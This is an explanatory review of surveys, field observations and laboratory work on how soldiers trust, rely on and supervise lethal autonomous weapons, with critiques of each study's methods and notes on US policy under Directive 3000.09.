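# Laboratory Experiments and Field Surveys on How Soldiers Interact with Lethal Autonomous Weapons

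## What is being studied, and why surveys were thought insufficient

A lethal autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. Soldiers will have to switch such weapons on, work beside them and answer for what they hit, so armies want to know how soldiers behave around them. Researchers have studied this mainly by giving questionnaires to soldiers at exercises and demonstrations, and by running laboratory experiments in which they set the conditions, vary chosen factors and measure what people do. The questionnaires often cover weapons that act alone, while most experiments so far have tested software that advises a person, who then decides whether to shoot.

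Between December 2023 and September 2024, a group at the US Army's Armaments Center in New Jersey, which develops guns and munitions, gave four questionnaires to soldiers, most of them American. Some soldiers took part at live-fire events, range exercises or force-on-force exercises (mock battles between two units using simulated munitions), and others answered online. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports on the questionnaires and proposes a parallel programme of laboratory experiments. The group argued that experimental controls could reveal more about the factors that affect how soldiers interact with lethal autonomous armaments, and that engineers could use that knowledge to build weapons around the soldier.

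The proposal is two sentences long and specifies no task, hypothesis or factor to vary. Its stated purpose is to increase lethality, although much of what the survey respondents wanted concerned holding fire: emergency stops, safety for friendly troops and less collateral damage. An experiment could serve either aim, but a researcher who measures success by fast hits may draw the opposite lesson from the same trial as one who measures it by avoided mistakes.

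### What went wrong with the questionnaires

Only one of the four questionnaires, with 15 open questions and 88 respondents, was directly about autonomous weapons. The largest, with 140 respondents, was about battlefield robots, armed or not. In the other two, which went to 22 and 10 people, the researchers asked how much confidence an AI would have to report before the soldier took action. This question is about acting on a machine's advice, and a soldier might answer it quite differently from a question about letting the machine fire.

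The researchers wrote that future surveys should distinguish semi-autonomous from fully autonomous systems more clearly and use questions that are easier to read and answer. They also wanted soldiers to answer about a specific weapon after operating it, or at least seeing it demonstrated, so that the answers would rest less on abstract speculation. They could collect only limited demographic information, and they told readers to treat the confidence thresholds with caution because so few people had supplied them.

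Some survey respondents refused outright to use a lethal autonomous weapon, some fully accepted it, and some would accept it only if a human pulled the trigger. A weapon whose trigger a human pulls is not fully autonomous, so some of the disagreement among soldiers may have arisen because they were picturing different machines.

Mezzacappa and colleagues planned to write better questionnaires, which would fix most of these problems, but two would remain. First, a soldier answering a questionnaire is predicting his own behaviour, perhaps in a kind of danger he has never faced. Second, some of the questions they wanted to ask soldiers next are comparisons, such as how best to present information to commanders and operators, or which emergency stop works best for someone supervising the weapon. Soldiers' preferences only partly answer such questions. Researchers also need to build two stop controls,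 for example, and test which one lets people halt the weapon in time.

### Three kinds of system and three human tasks

An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. For example, a soldier might switch on a gun turret at the edge of a camp at dusk, and from then on it detects, tracks and fires at incoming drones on its own. The soldier supervises the turret by choosing when and where to activate it, watching it, and stopping it if something goes wrong.

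A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only targets that a human has selected. For example, a soldier picks out a tank and launches a missile, which then steers itself to that tank. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) point out in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* that a precision-guided munition may move, trigger and sometimes navigate on its own, but its targeting is not autonomous.

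A *decision-support system* is software that offers identifications or recommendations but does not fire weapons. For instance, a program might draw a box around a truck in a drone's video and label it "hostile, 80%". A human judges the advice and decides what to do.

These tasks differ in what happens when the human does nothing. Nobody shoots if the soldier with the labelled truck hesitates, but the turret shoots if the soldier watching it does. An experiment on advice therefore measures how readily people act on a machine's output. Supervision depends instead on how readily they interrupt a machine that is already acting, and the same person could be slow to do both.

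Real weapons do not always fit neatly into categories of autonomy. Firlej and Taeihagh split a weapon into four functions (trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility), each of which can be more or less autonomous. For example, the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets through motion detectors but does not fire on its own. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, likewise treat autonomy as a spectrum and note that no universally accepted standard exists for calling a weapon fully autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The lack of an agreed definition is less of an obstacle for experimenters than for lawyers, because experimenters can state exactly what the machine does and what is left to the person. Readers can then compare that task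 with the one soldiers will face.

### Trust, reliance and two ways of getting them wrong

In research on automation, trust is an attitude, a person's sense that a system will help them reach their goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is the person's behaviour, what they actually do with the system's output regardless of what they say about it.

Soldiers' stated trust in an AI can easily differ from how much they rely on it. Suppose a soldier writes on a questionnaire that he would want an AI to report 90% confidence before he fired on its word. Later, in a mock battle, his screen marks a figure in the treeline as hostile at 70%. He has three seconds to decide and cannot see the figure well himself, so he fires, relying on the AI more than his answer suggested he would. Another soldier might rate the same software very favourably but still check every label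 through her weapon sight, because on a quiet afternoon she can do so easily. Both could have answered the questionnaire honestly. Time pressure, workload and the effort of checking all affect reliance, and soldiers face none of these when filling in a questionnaire.

An autonomous weapon may give soldiers no advice to accept or reject, so researchers have to measure reliance in other ways. They could record whether a commander deploys the weapon at all, how close to it soldiers are willing to work, how often they look up to check on it, and how long they wait before pressing the stop button.

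Soldiers can trust a system too much. Their trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs in the conditions at hand. If the software correctly labels 95 of 100 vehicles in clear daylight but only 60 in fog, a soldier with calibrated trust will rely on it in daylight and double-check it in fog. A soldier who trusts it equally in both conditions trusts it too much in fog, too little in daylight, or both.

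Researchers call the two opposite errors automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias means following a machine's output, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert, when other evidence should have prevailed. For example, a soldier might fire at a vehicle labelled hostile despite seeing its ambulance markings, or walk past an armed man because his screen showed no alert. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output in favour of human judgement even when the machine is at least as reliable.

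An observer can't tell either error from good judgment without knowing how accurate the machine was and what else the person could see. Someone who overrules the software in fog, for example, might be averse to it or might be making the right decision. These facts are often unknown on a real battlefield, but a researcher can set them in a laboratory.

### Human judgement under Directive 3000.09

American policy has the same problem. Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. The most commonly cited definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the 2023 text. As Hepworth and colleagues quote it, the definition depends on whether a system can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The directive's central requirement is that designers build these weapons so that commanders and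 operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The policy does not require a human to approve every shot. Firlej and Taeihagh, working from the 2012 version, explain that American officials avoided the word "control" because it could suggest a tool dependent on constant human input. The policy relied instead on design, through rigorous checks of hardware and software, realistic testing, and training. A weapon that could not complete an engagement as its operator intended had to seek further human input or break off.

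The American delegation to the international expert talks on autonomous weapons defended this approach by arguing that an operator who only presses a button by reflex to approve the strikes a weapon recommends exercises little judgement, if any. This reflexive approval is automation bias. Because judgement depends on whether soldiers think before they press the button, nobody can tell from a weapon's design whether they will exercise it, and somebody has to observe how they behave.

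The 2023 version appears to be still in force in late 2026, though a replacement is overdue. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) to issue an updated directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update must ensure that the AI systems adopted respect the chain of command, but the paragraph ordering it does not mention human judgement. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) still treated the 2023 directive as current. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, so the update was due by 3 September. There has been no public sign of a new directive.

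Some caution is in order, because the Pentagon has quietly changed related guidance before. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, from June 2026, describes a revision of targeting doctrine that officials approved in April without disclosing it publicly. Its drafters envisioned moving from systems in which humans initiate actions to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. Soldiers would then supervise the AI instead of selecting targets or judging its advice. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

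Congress may also put the requirement into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition, and a Senate committee tried to clarify it in its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation bill. Under the draft, operators must be able to supervise a system and intervene or terminate its action, and the system must give them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected targets. The military would also have to keep a repository of failures and near misses, which could one day give researchers the evidence from real use that they now lack. As of mid-November 2026, Congress still had to negotiate and pass the final bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

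### What a survey and an experiment can each establish

A survey can establish what soldiers say they want, fear and would refuse to do, and open questions can reveal concerns that no engineer had thought of. Mezzacappa and colleagues listed finding the right questions to ask among their main goals, and a survey is a sensible tool for that. Its weakness is internal validity, which is how securely a study shows that the factor in question caused the difference observed. If soldiers who have worked with robots trust autonomous weapons more, the experience may have changed their minds, or soldiers who already liked robots may have volunteered to work with them. A survey that only records experience and trust cannot separate the two explanations. Surveying soldiers in the field also doesn't guarantee external validity, which is how far a result holds for other people, systems and settings, because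 that depends on who answered and what they had in mind. The Armaments Center's respondents were real soldiers, many of them fresh from an exercise, which helps. But they were whoever happened to be available, and many of the questions concerned a weapon they had not used.

An experiment can establish that changing one thing changes what people do. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns soldiers to two versions of the turret's stop control and then stages the same malfunction for everybody. Random assignment should spread prior liking for robots across both groups, so if one group stops the turret sooner by more than chance would explain, the control is the likely reason. This is strong internal validity, which was the aim of the 2025 proposal. External validity is usually weaker, because the volunteers may be students instead of soldiers, the turret may be a picture on a screen, and no lives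 are at risk. Most of the experiments also test how people respond to advice, not how they supervise an autonomous weapon. A finding that people follow a label too readily in a laboratory does not establish that they would do so under fire, and even if they would, they might still be quick enough to stop a weapon that had started shooting by itself.

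## What soldiers say in field surveys

### The four Armaments Center questionnaires

The Armaments Center's four questionnaires differed a good deal in subject and size.

| Questionnaire | Respondents | Format | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems | 88 | 15 open questions | Opinions and advice for engineers developing fully autonomous weapons |
| Robotic Assets | 140 | 10 statements to agree or disagree with | Robots on the battlefield, armed or not |
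| AI Confidence | 22 | 18 questions answered with a percentage | How confident an AI must be before the soldier acts, for a human, a four-legged robot and a vehicle, at different phases of the kill chain |
| AI Reported Confidence Levels | 10 | 16 questions answered with a percentage (a pilot) | The same question in several scenarios, under "weapons tight" and "weapons free" |

The kill chain is the sequence from detecting and identifying a target to engaging it and assessing the result. Under "weapons tight," soldiers may fire only at identified enemies, and under "weapons free," they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly.

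The four samples add up to 260, but the abstract of the paper by Mezzacappa and colleagues mentions only "over 130 Soldiers", so many people probably filled in more than one questionnaire. If they did, agreement between the questionnaires is weaker evidence than it would be from four separate groups. The researchers also pooled most of their findings. They report that soldiers were generally more comfortable with one use of AI than another, but not how many felt that way, and they give no separate results for the largest questionnaire, which was about robots.

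The paper also does not give the number of soldiers who refused outright to use a lethal autonomous weapon, who fully accepted it, or who wanted a human to oversee it, give it permission or pull the trigger. Outright refusal may have been common or limited to a handful of people.

Soldiers were generally more comfortable with AI that detects targets, identifies them or carries out surveillance, which the researchers called non-lethal tasks. The software itself doesn't fire in these tasks, but a wrong identification can still lead a soldier to shoot the wrong person. The preference makes sense if soldiers expect to catch the software's mistakes before anyone fires, but the questionnaires could not show whether they would.

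Respondents generally encouraged the development of autonomous weapons. They expected the weapons to make units more lethal, help soldiers survive and reduce their workload, but did not see them as teammates or substitutes for human fighters. They also expected to have to stay close to the system and watch it more carefully to make sure it was working. This extra monitoring may keep the weapons from reducing soldiers' workload, at least until soldiers learn when it isn't needed.

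Many of the soldiers' worries would apply to any new piece of equipment: malfunctions, bad weather, battery life, lost network connections, weight and ruggedness. Soldiers judged the whole weapon rather than the AI inside it, so improving the targeting software but not the battery may not make them like the weapon any better. They also doubted that the system could adapt when something unexpected happened, which is a worry about autonomy itself.

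### What soldiers wanted from the weapon

*Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025), a set of conference slides about the same questionnaires, gives more detail on how soldiers would use and control the weapons. Soldiers mostly pictured a company (typically 100 to 200 people) or a larger unit holding the weapons and lending them to platoons as needed, so that experienced people could oversee them. They pictured using the weapons for scouting, covering fire, carrying supplies and casualties, clearing dangerous routes, and going ahead of the troops to make first contact with the enemy. Only covering fire and first contact clearly involve shooting.

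The soldiers wanted one platform for flying, targeting and firing, with joysticks or console-style controllers and a good visual display. They were sceptical of voice commands because battlefields are chaotic. A weapon that someone aims and fires with a joystick is remote-controlled, so it is unclear from the slides whether these soldiers wanted to be able to take over from an autonomous weapon or were describing a machine that is not autonomous at all.

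Soldiers' most frequent advice to engineers was to make the weapon simple and reliable and not let it slow the unit down. They also asked for kill switches, self-destruct mechanisms, emergency stops and a display of the system's status. They wanted to control its lethality without that becoming a burden. One soldier summed up the priorities as "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me".

Mezzacappa and colleagues identified three requirements that set these weapons apart from conventional ones. The weapon must distinguish targets from everything else. It must show its status, its software's conclusions, and how the software reached them. Commanders and operators must be able to control it throughout the kill chain, especially by stopping it before it hits friendly troops or causes collateral damage.

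Soldiers also wanted a lot of information before they would use such a weapon. They asked how it tells friend from foe, how accurate it is, how often it had succeeded and failed on similar missions, and at what ranges it is safe and effective. Those who would decide whether to use it particularly wanted to try it themselves in a variety of difficult conditions. If they could not, they most valued the word of other soldiers who had. They also wanted test results from independent third parties. These sensible requests suggest that many soldiers did not regard their own answers as final.

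In their written answers, participants wanted the weapon to tell friend from foe with at least 90% accuracy. Some wanted 100% accuracy in identifying friendly forces and civilians, with no chance of friendly fire. No identification system is likely to meet that standard in combat, so a soldier who insists on it has in effect refused the weapon. When asked about particular targets and phases of the kill chain, soldiers wanted the AI to report at least 60% confidence before they acted, and 70–80% on average. These figures need not conflict with the accuracy demands, because a system's reported confidence is different from its accuracy and some steps in the kill chain are less drastic than firing. At most 32 people answered the two confidence questionnaires.

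The faults the researchers admitted in their method probably affected these answers. The unclear distinction between fully autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons may explain why some soldiers mentioned joysticks, and 15 open questions, some of them hard to read, are a lot of work for someone who has just finished an exercise. The demand for an emergency stop is probably reliable despite these faults, even from soldiers who have never used the weapon, because they would want one on almost any version of it. The confidence percentages are much less reliable.

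### Australian officer cadets

A survey at the Australian Defence Force Academy in early 2019 dealt with one of these faults by describing the machines more precisely. Galliott and Wyatt report the answers of more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen, nearly all aged between 18 and 24, in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The cadets said how willing they would be to deploy in a team with potentially lethal robots at each of four levels of autonomy.

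Only 3.3% of respondents were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with a robot whose every function needs a human operator. The figure was 6% for a robot under human control that could perform some preprogrammed functions independently. The share who were willing or somewhat willing fell sharply, to 51.7%, when the robot could decide how to use force in predefined areas without direct human oversight, and the share who were unsure more than doubled from 6.8%. The most autonomous robot could set and complete its own tasks in any environment, without human input, and learn from its mistakes. Among navy midshipmen, 41.9% were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with it, compared with 48.2% of army cadets and 50% of air force cadets.

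Weighted by the size of each service, the three percentages of cadets unwilling to deploy alongside fully autonomous weapons come to about 47%. Galliott and Wyatt nevertheless conclude that a significant majority would be unwilling. That is true only if the cadets who were unsure are included. The researchers did include them elsewhere in the article, when they described almost 52% of army cadets as reluctant about the less autonomous robot. But being unsure about a machine that doesn't exist is reasonable, and it isn't the same as refusing to work with it.

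A bigger problem is that Galliott and Wyatt label the robot that uses force in predefined areas as semi-autonomous. A machine that decides how to use force in an area without direct human oversight, such as a turret that guards a camp at night, is already an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. The most autonomous robot in the survey also invents its own missions, which is far more than a weapon needs to do to count as autonomous. The headline result therefore depends on which robot is called autonomous. If it is the one that uses force in predefined areas, a narrow majority of the future officers surveyed were willing to deploy with an autonomous weapon.

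Twenty-seven cadets were reluctant to deploy even with a robot under complete human control, although Australian forces already use remotely operated turrets and drones. The researchers suspected that the phrase "potentially lethal robots" was enough to put some people off.

The cadets also rated the importance of possible risks and benefits. Over 86% thought the risk of inaccurate targeting and identification was important, and 83% thought safety was, which fits the American soldiers' concerns. Loss of human control was important to 75.5%, but accountability to only 59.4%. Between 83% and 89% thought reducing harm to their own forces, allies and civilians was important, while fewer than 12% thought this of enemy combatants. About a quarter rated cost savings as important, though defence planners often cite them as a reason to buy these systems.

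The respondents were students, most of them years away from commanding in combat. Galliott and Wyatt recommended a follow-up with sergeants and long-serving enlisted soldiers, who advise junior officers and influence how a unit uses its equipment. They also pointed out that a platoon whose lieutenant distrusts a robot may leave it behind, a problem that surveys can help identify early.

### Serving officers

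Researchers have also surveyed officers with decades of service. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes an October 2023 survey experiment at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, where the American military sends officers who may become generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that US Army forces adopt in a large war against an adversary of similar strength. A computer randomly varied nine features in each description, including the technology's purpose, precision, autonomy, regulation and effect on casualties. The officers rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale. The random variation allowed Lushenko to estimate how much each feature changed the rating.

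Lushenko rescaled the trust ratings to run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning neither trust nor distrust. Officers' ratings averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous technology and 0.68 for technology under partial human control, so they leaned toward trusting both. The difference is about a third of a point on the original scale. Officers trusted manually operated AI less than AI under partial human control, so more human control did not always mean more trust. Full autonomy reduced trust more when the technology was meant to carry out strikes.

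Civilian casualties affected trust much more than autonomy did. Moving from the lowest number of civilian casualties to the highest cut trust by 0.31, or more than a point on the five-point scale. Greater precision raised trust from 0.59 to 0.70. One officer wanted precision above 95% from strike systems with no human to hold accountable. American and international regulation also increased trust. These officers seem to have cared more about what the technology would do than whether a human controlled it, though the result partly reflects how extreme the casualty figures were. One officer mentioned a scenario with 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties, which would make almost any other factor seem minor.

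Whether China or Russia was also using the technology made no clear difference. It may matter more to the American public. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 39% of adults supported the development of AI weapons, rising to 53% if another country was building them. But people can support a weapon's development without trusting it. An officer, for example, could want the army to have a weapon that he would hesitate to use.

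Lushenko's two accounts of the war college survey differ on what it measured. His article presents it as a study of trust in AI for strategic decisions, the kind that leaders make in a crisis. *Trust but Verify*, his earlier essay for the Modern War Institute, presents it as a study of trust in machines on the battlefield. The survey's scenarios fit the battlefield description better, because they involve strikes, intelligence collection, and ground, air and space platforms. Neither account separates trust in advice about a strike from trust in a machine that carries one out.

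Lushenko is also franker in the essay about the survey's limits. He used a convenience sample of nearly 100 officers, which does not represent the US military. To check that the answers were stable, he showed respondents one scenario twice, and they gave the same answer 87% of the time. But he acknowledges that the survey did not recreate the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains American students to become officers. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly if these contributed most to the mission's success. This seems to conflict with the Australian results, in which cadets put accuracy near the top of their concerns, but people can call accuracy important and still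 trade it for something else when a scenario forces them to choose.

For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 officers on Finland's General Staff Officer Course between 2023 and 2025. Most had 10 to 15 years of service, and 69% of those invited took part, a higher response rate than most military surveys get. The questions covered AI in military operations and cyberwarfare, not autonomous weapons in particular. Officers strongly supported AI for demanding military tasks as long as humans stayed involved in decisions.

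The researchers describe this as keeping a human "on the loop", which usually means a human supervises the machine and can step in. In many comments, officers went further and said that a human should always have the last word, especially on lethal force. A weapon that fires unless somebody stops it would keep a human on the loop, but it would not obviously give a human the last word. Some officers suggested that AI could give orders to autonomous systems but not to people.

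Opinion in Finland also moved quickly. In the autumn of 2025, most comments on whether to confine AI to routine data collection and monitoring said that the military should use it as widely as possible, because limits would only give the adversary an advantage. The respondents were different officers on a later course, so it is not known whether individuals changed their minds. Still, surveys from 2019 or 2023 may no longer reflect what soldiers think of AI.

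### What a structured scenario adds

*Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment* (Verdiesen and Dignum, 2022), a small Dutch study, gave experts from the military, government, research, industry and a non-governmental organisation the same scenario and asked for the reasons behind their answers. Twelve people gave usable answers. About a fifth of the panel was military, so this is not really a survey of soldiers, but researchers can learn a lot from the method and could easily use it with soldiers.

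In the scenario, an armed drone protects soldiers who are clearing a road of improvised bombs. It detects movement behind a large rock 300 metres from them and identifies weapons aimed at them. Participants considered five things that the drone might do:

- warn the soldiers and take no further action
- ask permission to attack
- attack automatically
- identify three people by their faces, with 99% confidence, as members of an opposing group, and attack automatically
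- make the same identification, share it with the commander and ask permission to attack

Participants could also answer that none of the options was acceptable. They wrote down an advantage and a disadvantage of each option and ranked all the options. They then chose the values at stake, such as safety or accountability, discussed them online and ranked the options again.

Participants found the warning most acceptable, followed by the two options in which the drone asks permission. The two automatic attacks ranked below these, just above rejecting every option. This resembles the American soldiers' preference for non-lethal tasks, but here it was clear to participants which machine they were judging. The disadvantages they named included a late response to the threat, false identifications, dehumanisation of the target and automation bias.

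The discussion also revealed a disagreement that a ranking could not have shown. Military participants took the 99% confidence figure as a sign that the system was more reliable, while an expert in computer vision thought that 99% was too uncertain and that the figure made the system harder to understand. The American soldiers who wrote down the confidence they would require from an AI may also have interpreted such figures differently from one another, but their questionnaires included no discussion that could have shown this. The military participants also judged the scenario by the rules of engagement and by whether the people behind the rock showed hostile intent, neither of which the drone reported.

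The study's main claim, that discussing values changes people's judgements, is much less convincing. The two automatic attacks swapped places between the two rankings, so that the one with the 99% identification became slightly more acceptable. The other options kept their places, and most participants said that they had not changed their order or had not meant to. Verdiesen and Dignum suggest that some changed it unconsciously. But with 12 people and no comparison group that ranked the options twice without a discussion, the swap could easily be chance. Even a reliable change would be hard to interpret, because the two attacks differ in several ways: one adds facial recognition and membership of an enemy group as well as a percentage.

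### Randomised scenarios in public opinion research

Researchers who study civilians have often used randomised scenarios outside the laboratory to isolate such differences. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2015 American experiment in which 41% supported autonomous weapons presented as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives, against 61% when the weapons protected American soldiers and worked better. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested three objections: that the weapons might cause accidents, that nobody would be responsible, and that automated killing is undignified. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Unveiling Public Perceptions of "Killer Robots"!*, people quickly came to favour the weapons when they read that these were less likely than human-operated ones to misidentify targets, while mentions of responsibility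 and dignity had little effect. A later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China found similar responses to information about risk in all four countries, according to the Center's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) did not randomise in *Beyond Killer Robots*. Their 9,000 respondents in nine countries rated the same six military uses of AI, and a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention had the least support in every country. Random assignment lets researchers conclude that a lower stated risk of error caused people to approve of a weapon more, but these are the opinions of people who have not had to stand next to the weapon or decide when to stop it.

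## Soldiers observed in exercises, live fire and a virtual environment

Most people who answered these surveys had never operated the weapons they were judging. The Armaments Center researchers who gave out the four opinion questionnaires also observed soldiers training with armed drones and robots and recorded what they did and said (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*). The work was part of the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), which the US Department of Defense set up in 2023 to help ensure that AI systems are safe and reliable before troops receive them. The Armaments Center's Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory had the job of developing ways to measure calibrated trust in AI-enabled weapons.

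### The six events

The laboratory collected data from 114 soldiers, most of them infantry. That number is the sum of attendance at six events, and the researchers do not say whether anyone went to more than one.

| Event | Soldiers | What the soldiers did | What the researchers collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Fought two battles as a war game, with and without robots | Trust questionnaires and recorded group discussions after each scenario |
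| Drone demonstration | 10 | Watched and handled four drone systems | Trust questionnaires after each demonstration, video and audio |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Trained with new systems, then used them in mock battles | Trust questionnaires before and after training and after missions, video, audio, performance figures |
| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used networked sensors, weapons and vehicles in platoon exercises | Questionnaires before and after training and after the exercises, interviews, observation |
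| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and a simulated armed quadruped (a four-legged robot) | Performance, reliance, body movements, video, trust questionnaires, a group discussion |
| Live fire | 18 with a drone, 6 with an armed quadruped | Dropped training rounds on fixed targets, or shot at practice targets | Questionnaires before and after training and after use, video, audio, performance figures, interviews |

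A retired general led the table-top exercise, in which soldiers planned an attack and the seizure of a foothold, move by move, against an opponent who responded. They had three sets of equipment, the first of which had no robots. The second was what the Army might have in 2030, including four armed quadrupeds and five lethal drones, and the third, for 2040, had eight quadrupeds and ten drones. A war game like this can show what soldiers expect such weapons to do for them, but the participants did not have to depend on the weapons.

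The ten soldiers at the drone demonstration already had long experience with autonomous systems. Over two days they watched live fire, took the drones apart, reassembled them and heard why some had failed. Such explanations could matter a great deal for calibrated trust. A soldier who knows that a drone crashed because of a strong crosswind can still trust it on a calm day, while one who only saw the crash may stop trusting it altogether.

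The force-on-force exercise came closest to normal military use. It lasted three weeks, with activity by day and by night. Eleven members of one platoon trained with a lethal drone, used it in the mock battles and rated their trust in it four times: before training, after training, after the platoon's missions and after the larger company missions. Unlike a single questionnaire, repeated ratings from the same people can show whether trust rises or falls with use. The reason for any change is harder to identify from the ratings alone, because over the three weeks the soldiers also became more skilled, more tired and better acquainted with the drone's faults.

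The researchers stayed with the operators and decision-makers for a month, from before the training until after the mock battles. They clipped body cameras to operators' uniforms, attached audio recorders to commanders and operators, put cameras on tripods and followed the units on foot. They wanted to learn what trust in an autonomous weapon means to soldiers by watching them, instead of starting from a textbook definition. Such recordings could show how much soldiers relied on the weapon in ways that no questionnaire would reveal. For example, a commander might praise the drone in a briefing and then plan an attack that doesn't depend on it.

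It is unknown whether any of them did so. Mezzacappa and colleagues give no trust scores from any of the events, and wrote in 2025 that they were still processing and analysing the data. The laboratory does not appear to have published results since. An Army profile of it, Barth's *Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory serves as bridge between Soldier and system* (2026), describes the data collection and says the Army's Robotics Requirements Division will use the data in discussions about future autonomy, but reports no findings on trust. In April 2025, CaTE did release a guidebook on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons, according to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026). Five months later, the DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for testing such systems during development, still described the Pentagon's ways of measuring how people work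 with them as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

### How the exercises shaped the virtual environment

The virtual environment is the clearest link so far between watching soldiers in the field and testing them in a laboratory. The researchers took its terrain and scenarios from the table-top exercise. They also built in the difficulties, operator mistakes and machine errors they had noted in the war game and the force-on-force exercise. Soldiers then fought with virtual versions of the armed drone and the quadruped, using the same controllers as in the live exercises.

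Building observed mistakes into a simulation has an advantage over inventing them, because a designer who has never watched a platoon use a drone might include dramatic failures, such as the drone attacking its own side, and leave out everyday ones. If operators in the field kept losing track of which way their drone was facing, for example, researchers could reproduce the problem in a simulation and test whether a different display solves it. They could also have every soldier face the problem at the same moment of the same mission, whereas in a mock battle it might happen to one operator at noon and to another at night under attack. Mezzacappa and colleagues do not list the mistakes they built in, so other researchers cannot yet reuse them or check how faithful the simulation was.

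The simulation also let the researchers study weapons that act more independently than any the Army could safely give a platoon. *Exploring Soldier performance 'at both ends of the barrel'* (Mezzacappa, 2018), an earlier article about the laboratory, explains the reasoning. Programmers can simulate a highly autonomous weapon, so soldiers can use it and react to it in a simulated fight years before engineers can build one. The robot does not even need working software, because a researcher in another room can supply its movements and speech. The drawback is that a simulated machine makes only the mistakes somebody gives it, so the simulation may miss ways that real software would fail.

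One aim was to find out how trust changes with the level of autonomy, which is the programme's most directly relevant question for weapons that act alone. The researchers call the work controlled testing, but they do not report how many levels of autonomy they compared, whether every soldier tried each one, or whether they randomised the order. Those details determine whether a difference in trust could be attributed to autonomy. If every soldier used the most autonomous version last, for example, practice alone might make them trust it more.

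In another simulator study from the same laboratory, on remote-controlled vehicles, 20 active-duty soldiers tried eight hand controllers (Cheng 2025, *Warfighter Systems Integration of Robotic Combat Vehicle Controllers*). They used seven to drive through an obstacle course and five to shoot at 20 stationary targets. In the shooting task, the soldiers preferred one controller but destroyed the targets faster with another, while firing about the same number of rounds with all five. They may therefore have preferred the worse controller. The evidence for the difference in speed may be weak, however, because Cheng marked differences on that measure with p-values up to 0.09, a looser standard than the customary 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the controllers were equally good.) The soldiers aimed and fired themselves, so the study does not show how they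 would supervise a weapon that chose its own targets.

Real danger is the hardest thing to reproduce in a virtual environment. A soldier who lets a virtual drone fire on a virtual friend can restart the scenario, and members of the laboratory told Barth that they struggle to attach consequences to simulated events in a safe, repeatable way.

### The trust questionnaire and its four factors

The researchers needed a way to measure soldiers' trust in both the simulation and the field. Published questionnaires had been validated mainly on civilians and on young military personnel with little operational experience, and their general questions did not cover what is particular to trusting a weapon in battle. The researchers therefore wrote their own questionnaire, with help from a major and a senior sergeant whom they reached through the military academy at West Point.

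In the new questionnaire, soldiers could say whether they would prefer an AI or a "battle buddy" (a fellow soldier who looks out for them) and explain each answer. It focused on actions that could get people killed, such as staying hidden, avoiding friendly fire, providing covering fire, guarding a flank and carrying out an order to kill without close supervision. Soldiers answered some questions with a rating from 1 to 5, some with true or false, and some with a short written answer.

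The researchers ran a factor analysis to check what the questionnaire was measuring. This is a statistical method for finding out how many separate opinions lie behind the answers to a longer list of questions. For example, if soldiers who agree that a drone follows the plan also tend to agree that it reaches its target, a single opinion about how well the drone works could explain both answers. The analyst calculates how closely the answers to every pair of questions move together, then looks for a small number of underlying opinions, called factors, that would account for the whole pattern.

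Each question has a loading on each factor, a number that shows how strongly the two are connected. If the loading is near 1, people who score high on the factor nearly always rate the question highly. If it is negative, they tend to rate the question low. A loading near 0 means there is little or no connection. Researchers name each factor by reading the questions that load heavily on it and deciding what they have in common.

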